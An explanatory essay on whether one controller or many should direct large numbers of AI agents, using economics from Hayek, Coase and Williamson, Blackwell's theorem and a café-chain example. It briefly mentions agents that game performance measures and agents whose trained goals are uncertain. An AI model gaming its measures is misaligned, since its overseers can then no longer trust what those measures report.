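# Benefits of decentralised and centralised control of advanced AI

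## What centralised and decentralised control of AI mean

Centralised and decentralised control are two ways of directing large numbers of AI systems. A controller is whoever has the final say over what a set of AI systems does, whether a person, a firm, a state or another AI. Under centralised control, one controller can overrule any decision in the system, even if it delegates most of them. Under decentralised control, several controllers each have the final say over their own part, and none can overrule the others.

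Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as planning, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. A trained model does the planning, and any number of agents can run the same model at once. These agents are copies of one another, take few resources to make and exchange messages far faster than people do. Human organisations spend much of their effort coordinating separate decisions, so such agents might let one controller direct far more than any company or government has managed. They might equally let separate controllers work together smoothly. It is an open question whether a single controller could then match two advantages of decentralised control, which are wider exploration by agents that differ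 and better use of local knowledge.

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, control the strongest publicly available models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which the same three accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs.

### Where the question comes from

Economists debated a version of this question from the 1920s to the 1940s. Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, and planners could not compare costs. Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 with a central planning board that would set prices itself. As Henderson recounts in *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, the board would raise prices to end shortages and lower them to end surpluses. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge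 in Society*, replied that the facts a planner needs are scattered among the people on the spot. He noted that everyone accepted the need for planning, and that they disagreed over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan a part of it. Who won is still disputed. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two histories of the debate. In the one leading economists told after the war, Lange won by showing that planners could find the right prices through trial and error. In the later one, the two sides were addressing different problems. Lange had in mind a fixed set of equations to solve, while Mises and Hayek were thinking of an economy that changes too constantly for anyone to write the equations down. Faster computers help with the first problem and perhaps not at all with the second, though Cottrell and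 Cockshott reject both histories and think computing power does matter to the debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, have since reopened the debate by arguing that AI can turn much of the scattered knowledge into data that a centre can store and use.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) extends the question from economies to the whole world order. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom says a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with goals of their own, and a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal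 diversity. A world where nobody could overrule anybody else could also count as a singleton, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values or everyone followed one self-enforcing moral code. Centralised control does not require a singleton. A firm with the final say over its own ten thousand agents has centralised control of them, even if the world contains a thousand such firms.

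### Owner, final say, location and model

Whether control of a group of AI agents is centralised depends only on who has the final say over them, not on who owns them, where the computing takes place, or whether they share one model. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, drew a similar distinction for software in his essay *what does decentralization really mean*. He separates the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that control them, and both from whether the system behaves like a single object. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages on machines close to their readers, can span the world under one company's control. A blockchain also runs on many machines, but no single party controls it, even though all the machines maintain one agreed record.

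AI agents allow the same mixtures. A bank might run its customer-service agents on one developer's model and its coding agents on another's, in data centres on two continents. There is still one controller, because the bank can stop or redirect any of them. This remains true when the controller delegates work. Reid and colleagues report that commercial coding tools already split a job among several worker agents in parallel. The workers choose how to do their share, but whoever directs the whole job can discard the result. A controller with too many agents to watch may approve nearly everything they propose. Control is still centralised, as it is under a very permissive head office, because the controller keeps the final say.

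Control of AI can be spread across many parties who all use the same model. If a hundred firms rent agents from one supplier and each sets its own agents' tasks and permissions, there are a hundred controllers, but the agents are copies. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that copying within and between firms can lead to correlated mistakes, which do not cancel out in aggregate as independent ones would. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a related worry in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, that a market economy might itself lead a large share of humanity to get its information from one model.

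Where the computing happens is another separate matter. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a thousand people run the same download at home, each has the final say over their own machine, but they all use the same model, at least until they start to change it.

A supplier that rents out an AI model can alter or withdraw it for all its customers, but that does not give it control over each task. If the supplier began to direct what its customers' agents did, the hundred firms would keep their separate owners but have a single controller. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models this case, in which several software firms entrust the allocation of their AI capacity to one outside provider. The model divides the firms into N equal groups with one controller each, so every controller has a share of 1/N. A single controller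 serves all the firms when N is 1, and when N is very large, no controller is big enough to move wages or to affect a risk that all firms share.

As N falls, the controllers' incentives change even though ownership of the firms stays the same. A large controller takes into account that useful AI work raises the wages all its clients pay, so it has a reason to hold some of that work back. It also takes into account that diverting AI effort from real output to a proxy score raises the chance of a loss that hits all its clients together, so it has a reason to curb the diversion.

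Decentralised control can also involve shared rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which several organisations accept a common framework from open environments with no central authority. Control is decentralised in both as long as each organisation governs its own agents and none controls the whole system.

### Exploration, local knowledge and coordination cost

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig illustrate their theory with a café franchise that has a head office and local managers. The example also illustrates the basic terms. Suppose the franchise has ten cafés.

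Exploration means trying options of uncertain value in order to learn, rather than using the best option known. A café manager explores by putting a new lunch dish on the menu, without knowing whether anyone will buy it, instead of serving the usual soup. Most new dishes lose a little money, but when one succeeds, every café that hears about it can sell it too, including those that didn't pay for the trial. How much the chain learns also depends on whether its managers try different things. Ten managers who grew up with different food will probably test ten dishes, while ten who took the same training course may test the same two. Diversity means differences in beliefs, methods or information that lead agents to different answers. Agents that lack diversity have high error correlation, which is the extent to which they tend to be wrong on the same questions, on a scale from 0 for independent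 errors to 1 for identical ones.

The manager also knows that the school across the road closes early on Wednesdays and that the left side of the oven runs hot. Hayek called this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and his examples include a partly idle machine and a ship with spare room in its hold. The people on the spot have this local knowledge. The manager could write some of it down for head office, but other parts are tacit. She can tell from the look of the queue that people are about to give up and leave, and she could not fully explain how.

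Coordination cost is what the chain loses or spends in making separate decisions fit together. Say all ten cafés buy bread from one bakery. If each manager orders without considering the others, the bakery runs out on Monday and throws loaves away on Tuesday. The waste is a coordination cost, and so are the phone calls that would prevent it. The usual argument for a head office is that it lowers these costs by reducing the number of links needed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count n(n − 1) links if n cafés all deal with each other directly, and n if each deals only with head office. For ten cafés that is 90 against 10, and for a hundred it is 9,900 against 100. (Counting each pair of cafés once would halve the larger figures, but the gap would still widen as the chain grew.)

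A café chain is under centralised control if head office writes every menu, or if managers write the menus but head office can remove a dish. Ten independent cafés whose only agreement is a bread rota are under decentralised control.

### Two meanings of "coordination costs are solved"

Suppose AI agents now manage the cafés and exchange messages at no cost. "Coordination costs are solved" could then mean that one head office can direct any number of cafés without loss, or that independent cafés can agree and act together without loss. People who discuss advanced AI often consider only one of these meanings, although the two have opposite implications for how many controllers there should be.

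Under the first meaning, the usual limit on a firm's size may not apply. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use, since a buyer has to discover prices and negotiate contracts, while a manager can give an instruction. He then asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" Part of the answer is that instructing people gets harder as their number grows. Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles look specific to humans. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and most of them dislike work, so somebody has to watch them. Artificial agents can share information almost instantly, and a designer could in principle train them not to shirk. In a model Hadfield and Koh describe, an economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries, as organisational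 costs fall and markets come to reward similar capabilities.

The point about communication seems stronger than the point about shirking. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising for. A head office would therefore still have to monitor its agents, even if none of them shirked.

Under the second meaning, the usual reason to centralise may disappear. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting between separate parties. If dealing with outsiders becomes that much easier, a firm has less reason to bring work inside, and *The Headless Firm* (2026) concludes that the efficient firm may shrink. Software may also permit kinds of agreement that people cannot manage. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever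 the other does, so two players who cannot bind themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz for players that are programs and can read each other's source code. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching to a different program, even if they meet only once.

There are frictions on this side too. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion, and they expect some sellers to obscure their prices. *The Headless Firm* gives reasons why costs may fall unevenly, including the expense of moving a company's core records between systems. Easy agreement between separate controllers can also be unwelcome to others. In experiments, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Buterin's essay defines collusion as "coordination that we don't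 like".

Neither meaning describes the present. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 often had several agents but rarely connected them by design. As limiting cases, though, the two meanings expose a gap in the usual reasoning. On Coase's account, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making the same transaction on the market. Firms therefore grow when internal costs fall faster than market costs, and shrink when the reverse happens. But if both costs fall to zero, the rule no longer determines how large a firm should be. One chain of ten thousand cafés and ten thousand independent cafés would get their bread equally well. The choice between them would depend on other things, such as whether the cafés would still try different dishes if one office had the final say over every menu, and whether anyone would still act on what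 each manager knows about their own café.

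## The argument that one controller can copy whatever many controllers do

There is an argument that a single controller would keep both of these advantages. Suppose someone buys ten independent cafés and tells each manager to carry on exactly as before, so the menus and takings stay the same. The owner then gives instructions only on decisions the ten could make better together, such as ordering bread. The chain now does better than ten separate cafés on bread and equally well on everything else.

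Under the policy economists call selective intervention, a controller leaves its units alone except where stepping in improves the result. Suppose there are n units, and each learns something (x₁ for unit 1, x₂ for unit 2 and so on) and then acts on it. Under separate control, unit 3's action can depend only on x₃ and on whatever the other units tell it. A controller that knows everything from x₁ to xₙ can make every action depend on all of it, but it can also have unit 3 respond to x₃ alone. The controller can therefore choose any plan the separate units could, along with many they could not carry out, so its best plan is at least as good as theirs by any single measure of success.

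The controller can leave most decisions to others. For example, if a manager knows something that head office doesn't, head office can let her decide. It only needs to know enough to recognise when its own instruction would be better than her decision.

### Why free information should not hurt

Free extra information never lowers the expected payoff of a single decision-maker who makes the best use of it. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. A real head office might still decide better with fewer reports, because people can receive more of them than they can use well.

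Suppose a café manager has to choose each morning between cooking a big lunch and a small one, and the day is equally likely to be busy or quiet. A big lunch makes £100 on a busy day and loses £40 on a quiet one. A small lunch makes £40 either way. Without a forecast, she cooks the small lunch because the big one makes only £30 on average. If she has a forecast that is right 80% of the time, the big lunch makes an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = £72 after a "busy" forecast, so she cooks it then and cooks the small one after a "quiet" forecast. Her average rises from £40 to £56. If the forecast is right only 55% of the time, the big lunch makes an average of £37 even after a "busy" forecast, so she always cooks the small one and still makes £40. Bad information doesn't lower her average because she can ignore it, just as a head office can act as if it had never bought the cafés.

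Blackwell's theorem compares whole sources of information. Source A is a garbling of source B if someone could produce A by adding noise to B, without looking at the facts again. The 55% forecast is a garbling of the 80% one, since anyone could produce it by reversing the better forecast at random about 42% of the time. According to the theorem, A is a garbling of B exactly when every decision-maker who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence) does at least as well with B as with A in every possible decision.

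Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, apply the theorem to groups of AI agents. When agents vote or debate, the outcome depends only on what they privately know, so it is a garbling of their pooled private knowledge. No way of voting or debating can therefore do better than one ideal decision-maker who has the whole pool. This strongly favours centralised control, but Zhang and colleagues add that the pool usually can't be assembled, because one agent's private knowledge, which here includes its training data, is seldom available to another. Their practical method multiplies the probabilities that the agents give to each answer, and it exactly reproduces the verdict from the pooled knowledge only if the agents' knowledge is independent.

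The guarantee also depends on the decision-maker being free to choose the best response. Suppose the café chain has a rule that managers must follow the forecast. With the 55% forecast, the manager's average falls to £38.50, less than she made with no forecast. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that, under a fixed rule, better information is certain not to hurt only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the beliefs, meaning that the loss at an average of two beliefs is never less than the average of the two losses. Always picking the best action meets this condition, but following a rule of thumb may not.

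The argument also requires a single decision-maker. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) treats Blackwell's case as a game with one player. When there are several players, giving one of them more information can change how the others behave, and everyone may end up worse off. Managers in an ordinary company are separate players because they have their own careers and interests.

### A firm staffed by copies

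In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do basically anything a human can. His example is Google under an AI version of its head, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, decide every product's strategy and answer every customer. The managers have no separate interests because they are copies of the chief executive. Google could also copy whole teams, so a group that had worked unusually well together could take on a thousand projects at once.

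A central AI would spread its knowledge by continually sending out specialised copies of itself to work, and would then reabsorb what they learn. It might merge their experience through written summaries, by sharing the model's internal numerical states, or by editing its weights, the numbers set by training. Patel thinks it could make sense to spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone, because one strategic decision can be worth billions.

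If all this worked, the centre would know everything from x₁ to xₙ, and the copying argument would go through. Patel asks why any other firms would then exist. He expects firms to become much larger, but he doesn't think a single firm is inevitable, because a firm's internal plans still need an outside test such as profit and loss. He takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen. He says he is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. One of its footnotes counts against perfect merging, suggesting that AI agents may do better if they keep communicating in separate symbols, like words, because compressing a thought forces them to find what is useful in it.

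Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) had made a simpler case for the same conclusion, one that relies more on shared aims than on shared knowledge. If every worker in a company is an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, the company no longer loses effort to things such as monitoring and office politics, which arise because people want different things. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not control everything, and thought some countries might put their whole economies under one AI to out-compete the rest.

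### Williamson's puzzle

Nothing in the copying argument is specific to AI, so if it is right, it should have been right a century ago. An owner has always been able to buy a supplier and tell its managers to carry on. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1985) sharpened Coase's question about the size of firms. If a large firm can do everything a group of small firms can do and more, what stops it from absorbing them all? Laws against monopoly are part of the answer, but he thought there must also be a cost inside the firm.

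Williamson rejected several earlier explanations of why firms don't grow without limit, including one of his own. Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that nobody could manage a firm of unlimited size under real uncertainty. Williamson objected that merging two firms adds no uncertainty, and that the merged firm can leave each decision at the level that handles it best. In 1967 Williamson himself had argued that firm size is limited because messages degrade as they pass through a hierarchy. He cited experiments by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, including one in which eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch of an owl and ended up with a recognisable cat. By 1985 he thought this explanation failed too, since a head office that mostly leaves its divisions alone need not send everything through the top. If he was right, bad communication isn't what has prevented one giant firm,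 which undercuts the expectation that flawless communication between AI agents would make one possible.

His own answer begins with a supplier whose owner sells the business and stays on as its manager. He keeps whatever profit the division makes, and the parent company promises to interfere only where both sides together would gain. But he no longer owns the machines, so he overworks them and skips maintenance. The parent now controls the accounts and can reduce his profit by lowering the internal price of what he makes or by charging more costs to his division. He expects this, so he does not believe the promise. Both sides are then better off if he takes a salary, which gives him less reason to cheat but also less reason to excel. Divisions also have less reason to invent, because when one develops something valuable, the others can ask head office for a fair share of the credit. An independent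 supplier would refuse such a request.

Internal politics is another drawback of merging. Williamson expects a merged firm to promote people who smooth things over, and its managers to trade favours and keep buying from an internal supplier that ought to close. He also describes a "propensity to manage", in which decision-makers repeatedly overrate their ability to handle complexity and so intervene where they should not, often with good intentions.

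Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, finds that all the formal solutions economists have proposed share the idea that an owner who promises to stay out is still there afterwards and cannot commit to keeping the promise. A kinder owner would not solve the problem. In a model that Crémer published in 1995, a manager works hard partly because good results show that she is able. An owner who can observe her ability directly will know that she is good even when the results are bad. The manager foresees this and makes less effort, so the owner would have got more out of her by knowing less. In Blackwell's one-player case, knowing less can never help the decision-maker.

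Evidence from real companies is thinner than the theory, and it is mixed. The management scholar Nicolai Foss reviews some of his own work in *More on Selective Intervention*, on the blog Notes from a Strategy Scholar. His case study of Oticon, a maker of hearing aids, found that intervention from above made the company's experiment with a very flat organisation hard to sustain. A newer study, of 528 units in a European financial services group, found that units carried out strategy better in the parts of the company where staff saw headquarters intervene often. The newer study concerns how well units implemented plans from headquarters, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have come up with better plans if left alone.

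### Which obstacles remain when the staff are copies

Most of Williamson's obstacles exist because managers and owners want different things, and these obstacles disappear if the managers are copies that share the controller's goal. Such a copy gains nothing by wearing out the machines or by getting its own division the credit for an invention. It has no career to advance through favours and no need to prove its ability. It isn't working for a share of the profits, so it needs no promise about one. If the copies really share the goal, the firm can drop the incentives that Williamson thought it could not preserve.

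But agents given the same model may not have the same goal. Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising for, and this applies to copies too. Copies with different instructions may each pursue their own part of the job at the expense of the whole. The controller could also bring the old problems back through how it manages the agents. Patel suggests that an automated firm might give more capital and computing power to the departments that perform best. If the controller selects or trains agents on measured performance, it will favour those that look good on the measure, and some of them will do so by gaming it.

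The propensity to manage remains even if the goal is shared perfectly, because it comes from overconfidence and does not require selfishness. If the controller overestimates how well it judges lunch dishes, it will overrule managers who were right. A human head office might have a sceptical finance director who objects, but if the controller asks a copy of itself for a second opinion, the copy will probably make the same mistake. Selective intervention depends on the controller's ability to tell which interventions help, and sharing a goal does not improve that ability.

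The controller also still cannot make a credible promise to anyone who is not a copy. A landlord, an investor or a human inventor who brings it an idea still has to wonder whether it will pay as promised. Patel expects this problem to get worse for shareholders, who would know roughly nothing about a firm whose AI managers knew everything. Williamson recalls that Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. A controller might bind itself similarly, but to the extent that it cannot overrule a unit, control is no longer centralised.

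Even if nothing prevents one controller from copying many, the argument shows only that one controller need not do worse than many. Crémer points out that the argument also works in reverse. Two firms that would gain by merging could instead sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, so no merger would ever be worthwhile. If such contracts cost nothing, many controllers can also copy one.

### What the argument takes for granted

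The copying argument needs five things to be true of the controller and its agents.

1. What the units know reaches the centre intact. The merging in Patel's first essay would preserve even tacit knowledge perfectly. His later essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), describes something much cruder, in which agents write notes from one session to the next. He compares this to a line of beginners on the saxophone, each of whom reads the notes of those who went before. No set of notes would let the last one play well at the first attempt. Notes do help with some tasks. Luo (2026), in *EpiCon*, gave agents a shared bank of past lessons, and their average scores rose by 1.7 to 4.9 points. But a lesson in the bank may not reach the agent that needs it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that had stored the right rule for 154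 returning puzzles and retrieved it for only 40 of them.

2. The centre can process what it receives. Blackwell's result is about free information and a decision-maker who makes full use of it. Reading and weighing reports takes computing power and time, and a centre that repeats all of its units' reasoning does their work twice. If it checks only some of their decisions, it has to know which ones to check.

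3. Its agents judge independently. When the new owner tells ten managers to carry on as before, the chain keeps ten different minds. If the owner replaces them with ten copies, the same instruction no longer reproduces what the ten managers would have done, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that agents with overlapping training data add little to one another's knowledge, and they recommend a few agents whose knowledge is as independent as possible. Patel's later essay counts fewer than five prominent AI minds, all quite similar. He expects more variety once models learn from their own experience, although merging that experience into one model would tend to make them alike again.

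4. It wants to keep experimenting. Ten independent owners can each try a dish that the other nine think is a mistake. Under one controller, every such trial needs at least its tolerance, including the trials it expects to fail. The argument shows that a controller could allow as much exploration as separate owners would carry out, and gives no reason to think that it will.

5. Its aims and its model of the world are sound. Blackwell's guarantee uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, and if those are badly wrong, new evidence can lead to worse decisions. The guarantee also assumes updating by Bayes' rule. For anyone who updates differently, as *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out, it is not even clear whether to value information by that person's beliefs or by the correct ones. The payoff, too, is whatever the controller wants. If its aims are bad, doing "at least as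 well" means getting more of what it wants at the expense of everyone else.

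## How local knowledge reaches a centre and what is lost on the way

The copying argument assumes that whatever the units know reaches the centre intact. Suppose head office orders the bread for ten cafés. On Monday, a parent tells one café's manager that the school across the road will hold its sports day on Thursday, and the manager reckons that sixty extra people will want a sandwich. For this to change Thursday's order, she has to notice that it matters for bread and record it. Her report then has to be compressed along with everything else the cafés know, sent, and interpreted at head office, which has to act before the bakery starts work on Wednesday night. Knowledge can be lost at every step, and AI helps much more with some steps than with others.

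### Noticing and recording

Local knowledge doesn't reach the centre if the person who has it doesn't see that it matters. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, gives the example of a software developer who knows that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after deletion. The developer sees this as an ordinary technical compromise. Someone else in the company would recognise a privacy problem but has never heard of the store, even though nobody is hiding it. An AI agent could help because it can know both the code and the privacy rules. But it would still have to think to ask whether the store is a privacy problem, and if every agent is a copy, they may all overlook the same question.

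Recording local knowledge is a separate difficulty. Galiani points out in *AI at Your Side* that when a shopkeeper senses a shift in demand or an engineer improvises a substitute part, often nobody writes it down, or they do so too late. The café's till will show the effect of the sports day, but only on Thursday afternoon. An AI agent running the café could keep a record of every conversation it had, including the parent's remark on Monday, so much less should be lost this way.

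Tacit knowledge looks harder to record, because its holder can't put it into words. Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of it. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on while attending to it. When we recognise a friend, we attend to the whole face and rely on many details we could not list. British police at the time had a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could build a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film that showed him walking.

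Polanyi accepted that analysis can recover part of a skill. Motion studies, for example, identify some of the movements involved, and trainers can use the results. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement must still discover the knack of combining them.

Two experiments that Polanyi cites suggest how a centre could learn what people know but cannot say. In one, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, yet named the wrong syllables when asked. In the other, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, which the experimenters could detect by amplifying the electrical signal a million times. A head office that asked these people what they knew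 would have learned nothing, or something false, but it could have learned a good deal by measuring what they did. AI systems can learn from behaviour in this way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learn from experts' eye movements and from transcripts of their work, without anyone having to explain what they know. They concede that such systems do worst in rare situations, where there is little past behaviour to learn from, and that people were still better in 2025 at some rare medical diagnoses. They expect this human advantage to shrink.

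### Compressing: statistics and prices

Hayek had in mind a central planner who works from statistics. To produce a statistic, someone has to ignore differences of place and quality that may be crucial to a decision. If the ten cafés together have exactly as much bread as they need, the total doesn't show that one has twenty loaves too many and another twenty too few. Totals are also steadier than the details behind them. Hayek thought this steadiness misled economists into believing that few decisions were needed from day to day, when the totals were steady because people kept making small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another failed to deliver.

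This part of Hayek's argument is dated, because a modern head office can record every loaf in every café and doesn't need to work from totals. He concluded that knowledge of time and place cannot reach a central authority in statistical form, which leaves open whether it could do so in another form.

His account of prices has lasted better. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin is lost. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin then use less of it, without needing to know which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so users of those materials also economise, and the effect spreads to the substitutes of the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up moving in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know the cause, because the price gives most of them all the information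 they need.

Hayek does not claim that prices are exactly right. Galiani compares them to a gradient, which shows the direction to move but not the end point. A tin price that rises too far still leads people to use less tin.

However, a price does not show why a good is scarce. A can manufacturer should wait if tin is scarce because of a strike that will end next week, but should perhaps buy machines that work with aluminium if the largest mine is exhausted. Today's price could be the same in both cases, whereas a centre that knew the cause could tell everyone. Markets can partly make up for the missing information with contracts for future delivery, whose prices reflect how long traders expect the shortage to last.

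A single controller can also use prices. Hayek says that even one mind that knew all the facts would not rethink the whole economy at every small change, but would attach a number to each scarce resource and adjust by those numbers. A company can do the same with internal prices, and its units then need to know no more than Hayek's tin users. The danger is that whoever has the final say over a price can also suppress it. As an example of a government doing this, Galiani cites a 2019 study by Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian, which found that when San Francisco extended rent control, landlords withdrew a significant share of the affected homes from the rental market and rents ultimately rose.

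### How much has to be sent

Economists later formalised Hayek's idea. Building on work by Leonid Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter's *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974) studied an economy in which people trade a fixed stock of goods and each person knows only their own preferences and possessions. It proved that any process that always reaches an efficient allocation needs at least as large a set of possible messages as competitive prices do, provided people respond only to the messages and their own circumstances. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing.

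The theorem needs a continuity condition. Without one, a process could pack a long list of numbers into a single number by interleaving their digits, and the slightest error in transmission would ruin the message. Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker found most appealing, but fails under others.

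Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, calculates how much communication prices save. With N people and L goods, prices and quantities together take N(L − 1) numbers, or forty for ten cafés and five goods. A full description of everyone's preferences would take infinitely many, because it would have to value every possible combination of amounts. The forty numbers are only enough to confirm that a proposed allocation is efficient, with each café checking its own part. Finding the right prices may take many rounds of messages. The theorem holds whether the prices are announced by a market, Lange's planning board or a head office, so it is an argument against a centre that collects all the information but not against one that uses prices.

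It also assumes that goods can be divided as finely as anyone likes and that people prefer mixtures to extremes. Many real decisions don't fit these assumptions. An early slot in the bakery's oven and a van at half past six are worth little without each other, and half a van is worth nothing. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) studies how to allocate indivisible items like these. A price for each item may no longer be enough, and every possible bundle may need its own price, which may have to differ between buyers. With L items there are 2^L − 1 bundles, or 7 for three items and more than a billion for thirty.

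Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices at which each agent would choose the items it is given, even if the procedure isn't meant to be a market. When two agents are dividing the items, finding that allocation takes at least as much communication as a complete report of one agent's preferences. An ordinary market, with one price per item, therefore carries too little information to guarantee the best result. The proof already assumes that everyone reports truthfully, so giving all the agents the same goal would not reduce the communication needed.

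Accepting a less efficient allocation doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. Two bidders could avoid most of it by treating all the items as one lot and giving it to whoever values it most. But Nisan and Segal calculate that with forty items, the bidders would have to send about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing, to guarantee anything better than that. AI agents could send that much in seconds, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of items, so each increase in speed would allow only a few more. By the same formula, eighty items would require about 13 billion terabytes.

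These are worst cases, though, which allow agents to have any preferences. If a rise in the price of one item never makes anyone want less of another, one price per item is enough. If all the items are identical, a close approximation to the best allocation takes very little communication. An agent whose preferences follow a short rule could send the rule instead of a value for each bundle, and copies of one model would at least have a common language for writing such rules. Nisan and Segal wanted designers of auctions for bundles to say which kinds of preferences their auctions work for, and did not intend to show that such auctions are useless.

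### What an imperfect report costs

A small calculation shows how much an imperfect report matters. Suppose the right decision for a café depends on local conditions, which have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The loss from a wrong decision is the square of the gap between what the café does and what conditions call for. The manager sees the conditions exactly, while head office relies on a report that contains random noise with a variance of 0.25.

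Head office should scale down the reported figure, since part of any unusual figure is probably noise. Its best guess is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, of the reported figure. Scaling down the true part adds 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 to its expected loss, and the remaining noise adds 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, for a total of 0.2.

A manager who decides for herself makes no such error, but her decision may fit badly with those of the other cafés. If this poor coordination causes a loss of c, which head office is assumed to avoid, then head office should decide when c is more than 0.2 and the manager should decide when it is less. If AI reduces c to zero, local decisions are better by 0.2. But if AI also makes the reports perfect, head office's error is zero as well, and the two arrangements are equally good. Solving coordination therefore gives local control an advantage only while reports remain imperfect.

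Even then, the advantage is only over a head office that always decides, not over one that intervenes selectively. The same technology is also likely to reduce both losses. If the noise falls to 0.05, head office's expected error falls to just under 0.05, and it should then take over decisions with a much smaller coordination loss than before. Whether authority should move towards head office or away from it depends on whether reports or coordination improve faster.

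### When the sender has an interest in the answer

The noise described so far is accidental, but noise may also come from how the receiver treats the sender. Gogoll argues that companies believe developers about how software works but discount what they say about its effects on users, so a warning that combines the two is taken less seriously as it moves between departments. The sender may also be deliberately slanting the message.

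Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, analyse this last case. A company has two divisions, and each division's decision should suit its own conditions but stay close to the other division's decision. Each manager knows only their own division's conditions and cares more about that division, while headquarters cares about both equally. Messages are free to send, nobody can check them, and headquarters cannot commit in advance to how it will use them.

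A manager whose customers want something unusual then exaggerates how unusual they are, because he expects headquarters to settle on a compromise. Suppose he cares only about his own division, and a gap between the two divisions' decisions hurts each division as much as an equal gap between its decision and its own conditions. The formula of Alonso and colleagues implies that he wants headquarters to believe his conditions are one and a half times as far from normal as they are. Headquarters knows this, so it does not trust exact figures. In equilibrium, it learns from a manager's message only the range in which the truth lies, and the ranges are wider for more extreme conditions. With these numbers, 10% of headquarters' original uncertainty about his conditions, measured as variance, remains after he reports.

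If the managers make the decisions themselves and report to each other instead, they exaggerate for a similar reason, since each wants to pull the other towards his own position. With the same numbers, they communicate less accurately, and 18% of the variance remains. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more, so managers exaggerate more to it. They have less need to exaggerate to each other, because they have more to lose from a mismatch and so listen to each other more. When coordination matters ten times as much, about 14% of the variance remains after reports to headquarters and 15% after reports between managers.

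Decentralised decisions can work better than centralised ones even when coordination is very important. In the model, they do so however important coordination is, provided a manager gives his own division less than 17/28 of the weight, or about one and a half times what he gives the other. They also work better if coordination matters little enough, whatever the managers' bias. Headquarters does better only when the bias and the need for coordination are both large. Alonso and colleagues point to General Motors in the 1920s, where Alfred Sloan left decisions with the divisions and set up committees in which their engineers could exchange ideas.

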